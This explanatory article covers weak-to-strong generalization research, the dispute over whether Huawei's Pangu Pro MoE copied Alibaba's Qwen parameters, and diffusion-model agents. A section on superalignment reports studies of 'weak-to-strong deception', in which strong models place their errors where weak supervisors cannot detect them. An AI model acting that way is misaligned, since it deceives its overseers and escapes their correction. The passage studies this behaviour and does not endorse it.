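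A later paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), presents a loss that adapts to the teacher's confidence rather than the student's. In three tests with GPT-2 models, this loss scored 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than OpenAI's. The differences between all these losses are small, and none is clearly the best across tasks.

### What image classifiers can show about alignment

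Guo and colleagues argue that vision is a natural place to study superalignment because image networks overtook people on ImageNet as early as 2015. People already supervise networks that are better than they are at this task, and their labels contain mistakes. This is a reasonable argument for studying flawed labels. But superalignment is difficult because people could no longer check the answers, and on ImageNet they still can, since a score measures agreement with labels that people supplied.

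"Superalignment" also has a weaker meaning in this paper than in OpenAI's. Burns and colleagues ask how weak supervisors can control models much smarter than themselves. Guo and colleagues want a superhuman model to learn as much as possible from human input, which is mainly a question of performance. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, by Huang, Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2024), defines superalignment as learning from noisy labels when the task is too complex for experts to label and the model is stronger than they are. The vision paper fits this definition better than OpenAI's, though Huang and colleagues also want the resulting models to be safe and to follow human values.

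The errors in the vision experiments involve no deception. A small network confuses a wolf with a husky because it is small, and the student has no aim that could conflict with labeling the picture correctly. Burns and colleagues state that their plan assumes pretrained models are not deceptive. A loss that reinforces the student's own guesses depends heavily on this assumption. The loss helps if the student disagrees with its supervisor because it has better information, but it strengthens unwanted behaviour if the student disagrees because training has given it some other goal.

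In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when goals conflict. They trained strong language models to be harmless using a weak teacher's labels, while a second training signal conflicted with that goal. This signal rewarded harmful choices in one version and came from data about being helpful in another. They then examined the answers that the conflict had changed from right to wrong. A substantial share of these concerned cases that the strong model could judge confidently and the weak teacher could not. In the first set of tests, the share ranged from around 20% to more than 50%. It grew with the gap between the models.

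Yang and colleagues call this weak-to-strong deception, which is a strong term because their measure records where errors fall but not why. A more capable student will have more cases that only it can judge, so more errors will fall there by chance. Yang and colleagues checked this for one teacher and found that the share of errors rose faster than the number of such cases, so chance is probably not the whole explanation. They also saw a similar pattern without any conflicting goal, but they consider that result ambiguous because the teacher's wrong labels could have caused it. Whatever the cause, the errors fall where the supervisor is least able to notice them. Guo and colleagues gave their networks only one goal, so their experiments could not have revealed this problem.

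A second difficulty is that a superhuman model would probably be good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes, and might learn to repeat those mistakes instead of giving its best answer. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by writing the teacher's answer into every question, so that the student could copy it. Plain training then recovered almost none of the gap, compared with about 20% normally, and the confidence loss recovered about 5% instead of 80%. Weak-to-strong generalization therefore seems to depend partly on the student being bad at copying its teacher. Image networks with different designs may also be bad at copying one another, which would make the vision results look better than they should.

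Unfamiliar material also weakens the effect. Jeon and colleagues used a teacher trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs to label corrupted versions. The student ended up worse than the teacher for 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. On wildlife photographs, tissue slides and satellite images that differed from the teacher's training data, the new loss recovered only 2.4% of the gap on average, while OpenAI's loss recovered 2.8%. A method that learns how much to rely on each of three teachers recovered 16%. People supervising a superhuman system would often face unfamiliar material, so these figures may be a better guide than the 68% for ViT-B. *Robust SuperAlignment*, a 2025 paper on models that handle both images and text, reports that the standard approach works on clean images but generally fails to pass on robustness.

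In the most recent study, *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of saved versions of two language models, taken from different points in their pretraining, on a weaker model's labels. The early versions did worse than the weaker model. Later versions did better than it, though the improvement eventually levelled off. This supports OpenAI's explanation that weak labels bring out what a model has already learned.

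The CIFAR-100 students in the vision paper outscored their teachers without pretraining. This is consistent with Yao and colleagues, who make their claim about language models and accept that the effect can occur without pretraining in some other settings. It suggests that those students benefited from something other than pretraining, perhaps unusually accurate labels on images the teacher had already seen. The ViT-B experiment, which used a pretrained student and no true labels, is the closest match to OpenAI's design.

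## Huawei's Pangu language models and the dispute over their origin

Wang published his first paper on a Pangu language model two months before the superalignment paper, and by 2025 his work centred on the Pangu family. According to Pakistan Today's *Huawei denies claims that its Pangu Pro Moe model copied Alibaba’s Qwen*, Pangu's users are mostly in government, finance and manufacturing, while Alibaba aims its rival Qwen models more at consumers.

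Huawei trains Pangu on Ascend, its own line of AI chips. US export rules limit which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy, so China wants a domestic replacement. According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, Huawei is using Pangu to show that models trained on Ascend can compete with the world's best. That demonstration would be much less convincing if Huawei had started from another company's trained model.

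DigiTimes' *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* names Wang as head of Pangu from 2025, the year he also became director of Noah's Ark Lab. He had already worked on smaller versions. Yehui Tang, the first author of GhostNetV2, lists Wang on his website as last author of a set of Pangu models from February 2024, which have 1 to 3 billion parameters and are meant for phones and similar devices. The 2025 models were far bigger. Pangu Ultra has 135 billion parameters, and Huawei trained it on 8,192 Ascend chips. Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, has 718 billion, of which 39 billion are active at a time. Pangu 5.5, which followed in June 2025, has the same general design, as does Pangu Pro MoE, the 72-billion-parameter model at the centre of the dispute.

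### How Pangu Pro MoE shares work among chips

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary model uses nearly all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains dozens of small sub-networks called experts, and a router scores them and picks a few for each token. The model can therefore have many more parameters without needing much more computation.

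A model this large does not fit on one chip, so engineers spread the experts over several. The router may then pick experts that are on the same chip. In an example from the Huawei Pangu Team's technical report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), the router picks 8 of 24 experts spread over four chips. One chip holds four of the chosen experts and another holds none, so the idle chip has to wait for the busy one.

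The team's solution is to divide the experts into equal groups, put each group on its own chip, and make the router pick the same number from every group. In Pangu Pro MoE, the router chooses from 64 experts in eight groups of eight. For each token, it picks the highest-scoring expert in each group, so each chip runs one of the eight chosen experts. Four other experts process every token.

The team measures unequal work as

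imbalance = (load of the busiest chip − load of the least busy chip) / number of tokens

In a simulation with 64 experts on eight chips, a router picked eight experts at random for each of 16 tokens. The load across the chips was uneven almost every time. Grouping the experts by chip always reduces the imbalance to zero, because each token then uses exactly one expert on each chip.

This rule limits which combinations of experts the router can choose. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 experts from 64, and only 0.4% of them take one from each group. If the two best experts for a token are in the same group, the router can use only one of them.

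Equal work for each chip also doesn't guarantee equal work for each expert, since the same member of a group could win every time. During training, the team therefore added a penalty:

penalty = α · (f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + f₆₄p₆₄)

Here f is proportional to the share of tokens an expert receives, p is the average score the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty rises when the router keeps choosing the same few experts.

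To choose dimensions that suited the hardware, the team simulated candidate models with 60 to 80 billion parameters on two Ascend products. It then trained the model on 13 trillion tokens with about 4,000 Ascend chips. The first 9.6 trillion tokens were general text, the next 3 trillion emphasised reasoning, and the last 0.4 trillion were higher-quality and more difficult material. The model produces 1,148 tokens per second on each card, or 1,528 with speculative decoding, in which a process that uses less computation drafts several tokens and the model checks them together. In the team's own tests, the model outperformed several open models of the time, including Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

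### The fingerprint analysis

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE as open source on 30 June 2025 (Zhang, 2025, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub, alleging that Huawei had made the model by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means copying the parameters of an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and then training the result further.

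It is unclear who was behind the analysis. The paper version, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), lists six authors, while TMTPost reports that the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The GitHub post later disappeared, but an archived copy survives.

Each layer of a language model has four attention matrices, large grids of parameters called query, key, value and output. Together they control which other tokens the model draws on and what it takes from them. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each matrix, which measures how widely its numbers spread around their average. Pangu Pro MoE has 48 layers, so this gives a curve of 48 points for each of the four kinds of matrix. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the curves of two models, which is 1 if the curves rise and fall together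 perfectly and 0 if there is no such relationship.

The correlations between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models in all, including other Qwen models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and mixture-of-experts models from other developers. Most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, although some within the Qwen family reached 0.9.

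They also checked models whose origins are public. An Nvidia model fine-tuned from a Llama model had almost identical curves to the original. The closest parallel to the Pangu allegation is Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba made by upcycling one of its own smaller models. The curves of those two models were also similar.

### Huawei's denial, the anonymous letter and Wang's reply

Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation on 5 July. It said that it had not made the model by further training another company's model and that Huawei had built it entirely on Ascend chips, according to *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), a Reuters story in The Star. The lab acknowledged using portions of code from other open-source language models, but said it had followed the licences and marked the copyright in the source files.

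This explains the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's files, which TMTPost reports HonestAGI had cited as evidence against Huawei. Code specifies how a computer runs a network, while the parameters are the values the network learns in training. A developer can reuse Qwen's code and still train every parameter from scratch, so the copyright line is weak evidence of copied parameters. Code reuse does not explain the correlation, however.

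An anonymous letter then made the allegation more serious. Yangcheng Evening News' *华为人才离职创业公司估值1亿美元，曾获北大智能科学系博士学位* (2026) gives the letter's title as 《盘古之殇：华为诺亚盘古大模型研发历程的心酸与黑暗》, roughly "The Sorrow of Pangu", and says the writer claimed to be an employee. DigiTimes describes anonymous internal posts that alleged continued training on competitors' models and criticised the management of research. Neither outlet identifies a writer or confirms the claims.

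Li reports that Wang also responded inside the company, saying that Pangu was not developed entirely from scratch but that all its open-source components came from public communities, complied with the relevant rules and infringed no intellectual property.

Wang's reply seems to conflict with the lab's public position that it had trained the model from scratch, unless he meant code, which the lab had already acknowledged reusing. The reply is poor evidence for either side because Li paraphrases it instead of quoting it, and "components" could cover parameters as well as code.

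### How strong is the fingerprint evidence?

The method is generally good at recognising related models. Zhang and Goldstein (2025) report in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* that it reached 99.6% accuracy on a benchmark for tracing models to their source. The strong match is therefore a good reason to suspect that Pangu Pro MoE inherited parameters from Qwen.

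A score of 0.927 is hard to interpret, however. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) applied the method to models with a common base and mostly got scores of 0.999 or higher, clearly above Pangu's. For other models, the method did not reliably separate unrelated models from models of different sizes in the same series, and the scores for the two groups overlapped substantially even around 0.92. Chen and colleagues put their scores on a common scale from 0 to 1, so their 0.92 may not correspond exactly to HonestAGI's 0.927.

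Heavy retraining could also have lowered the score. The common-base models had received far less additional training than the 13 trillion tokens Huawei reports for Pangu. The most useful comparison would be the score of a model known to have been upcycled and then trained on trillions of tokens.

Similar training might produce similar statistics without any copying. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* lists shared architectures, data and teacher models among the possible causes of similarity. Zhang and Goldstein tested the effect of data by training four small language models from two random starting points on two datasets. The numbers that represent each token matched clearly between models with the same starting point, but did not match between models with different starting points, even after training on the same data. This makes shared data a less likely explanation for a strong match.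 However, some patterns appeared in the attention matrices of models with different starting points, and HonestAGI's main evidence comes from attention matrices.

The feed-forward network, the other main part of each layer, may be more informative. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* that feed-forward parameters separate independently trained models more clearly than attention parameters do. Yoon and colleagues saw a close match between Pangu and Qwen in the feed-forward parameters too, but they judged it from plotted curves and gave no correlation.

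Pangu's vocabulary of tokens differs from Qwen's, but this doesn't settle the dispute in Huawei's favor, because a developer can replace the vocabulary of an existing model. Zhang and Goldstein did this with a small Qwen model, setting the numbers for every token to zero and retraining. After training on 3.3 billion tokens, their own test again linked the model to the original Qwen, and they calculated the probability of coincidence as about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. In their comparison of 25 models, they list the origin of Pangu Pro MoE as unclear.

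Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite the Pangu dispute as a reason for building a public tool to check whether one model derives from another, because no neutral party had been able to recompute HonestAGI's numbers. Their tool combines several kinds of fingerprint and made no false match in 107 difficult comparisons. They conclude at most that a model's parameters are statistically consistent with derivation from another model. They note that distillation leaves no such trace, because the student inherits none of the teacher's parameters. A fingerprint therefore cannot show whether Huawei trained Pangu on text generated by Qwen.

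The correlation is substantial evidence of a link, but it does not prove that Huawei copied Qwen's parameters. Copies of the model saved early in training would be much stronger evidence, since they could show whether it started with random parameters or was upcycled from Qwen.

Yoon and colleagues go further and suggest that Huawei may have fabricated parts of its technical report. Parameter statistics cannot show what anyone knew or intended. Wang headed Pangu and was a core contributor to this model, but none of these sources establishes wrongdoing by him.

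### Diffusion language models and Wang's last months at Huawei

Most language models write one token after another and cannot revise what they have written. A diffusion language model drafts a whole passage and refines it over several steps, much as image generators turn noise into a picture. Wang published an essay on these models in January 2026. The following month he was last author on *DLLM Agent* (Zhen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper that tested a diffusion language model as an agent.

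Zhen and colleagues built two agents on 7-billion-parameter Pangu models, one that writes token by token and one that uses diffusion. Both had the same tools, instructions and training examples. Each has a planner that divides a question into smaller tasks and passes them to other agents that search the web or write up the results.

The diffusion model needed a different kind of training. The computer hides or corrupts parts of a correct action, such as a search request, and the model learns to restore them. Standard diffusion training would also corrupt the record of earlier steps, but an agent at work always sees that record intact. Zhen and colleagues therefore corrupted only the next action. They also kept some ordinary training:

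loss = error in restoring the action + 0.5 · error in predicting each next token

The second term helps the model keep its tokens in a sensible order.

They tested both agents on 110 questions from BrowseComp-zh, a set of difficult Chinese questions that require searching many web pages. Each agent had at most 15 turns per question.

| Measure | Token-by-token agent | Diffusion agent |
|---|---|---|
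| Correct answers | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Tool calls per question | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Turns per question | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| Questions with an invalid tool call | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Calibration error | 59% | 66% |

Both agents gave 17 correct answers out of 110, but the diffusion agent took over 30% less time. It also produced badly formed tool calls more than three times as often. Both agents were highly overconfident, and the diffusion agent had the larger calibration error, which is the gap between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right.

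Zhen and colleagues argue that the two approaches suit different problems. The token-by-token agent did better on chains of facts, where each answer leads to the next search (20% against 10%). The diffusion agent did better when an answer had to meet several conditions at once (24% against 12%) and when sources conflicted (26.7% against 13.3%). This is plausible, since a model that plans a whole action together can consider all the conditions. But the percentages fit groups of 40, 25 and 15 questions. If those were the group sizes, the differences are only four, three and two questions, and could easily be chance.

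The speed advantage is more convincing, but the way the two agents generate text may not be its only cause, because they started from different Pangu models. Zhen and colleagues cite another study that found current diffusion models too unreliable for agents, partly because they fail at long-term planning. Their own results on invalid tool calls partly support that concern.

Huawei announced that it would open-source Pangu in March 2026, shortly before Wang left. In September, it released the training code for its newer openPangu-2.0 models, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026).
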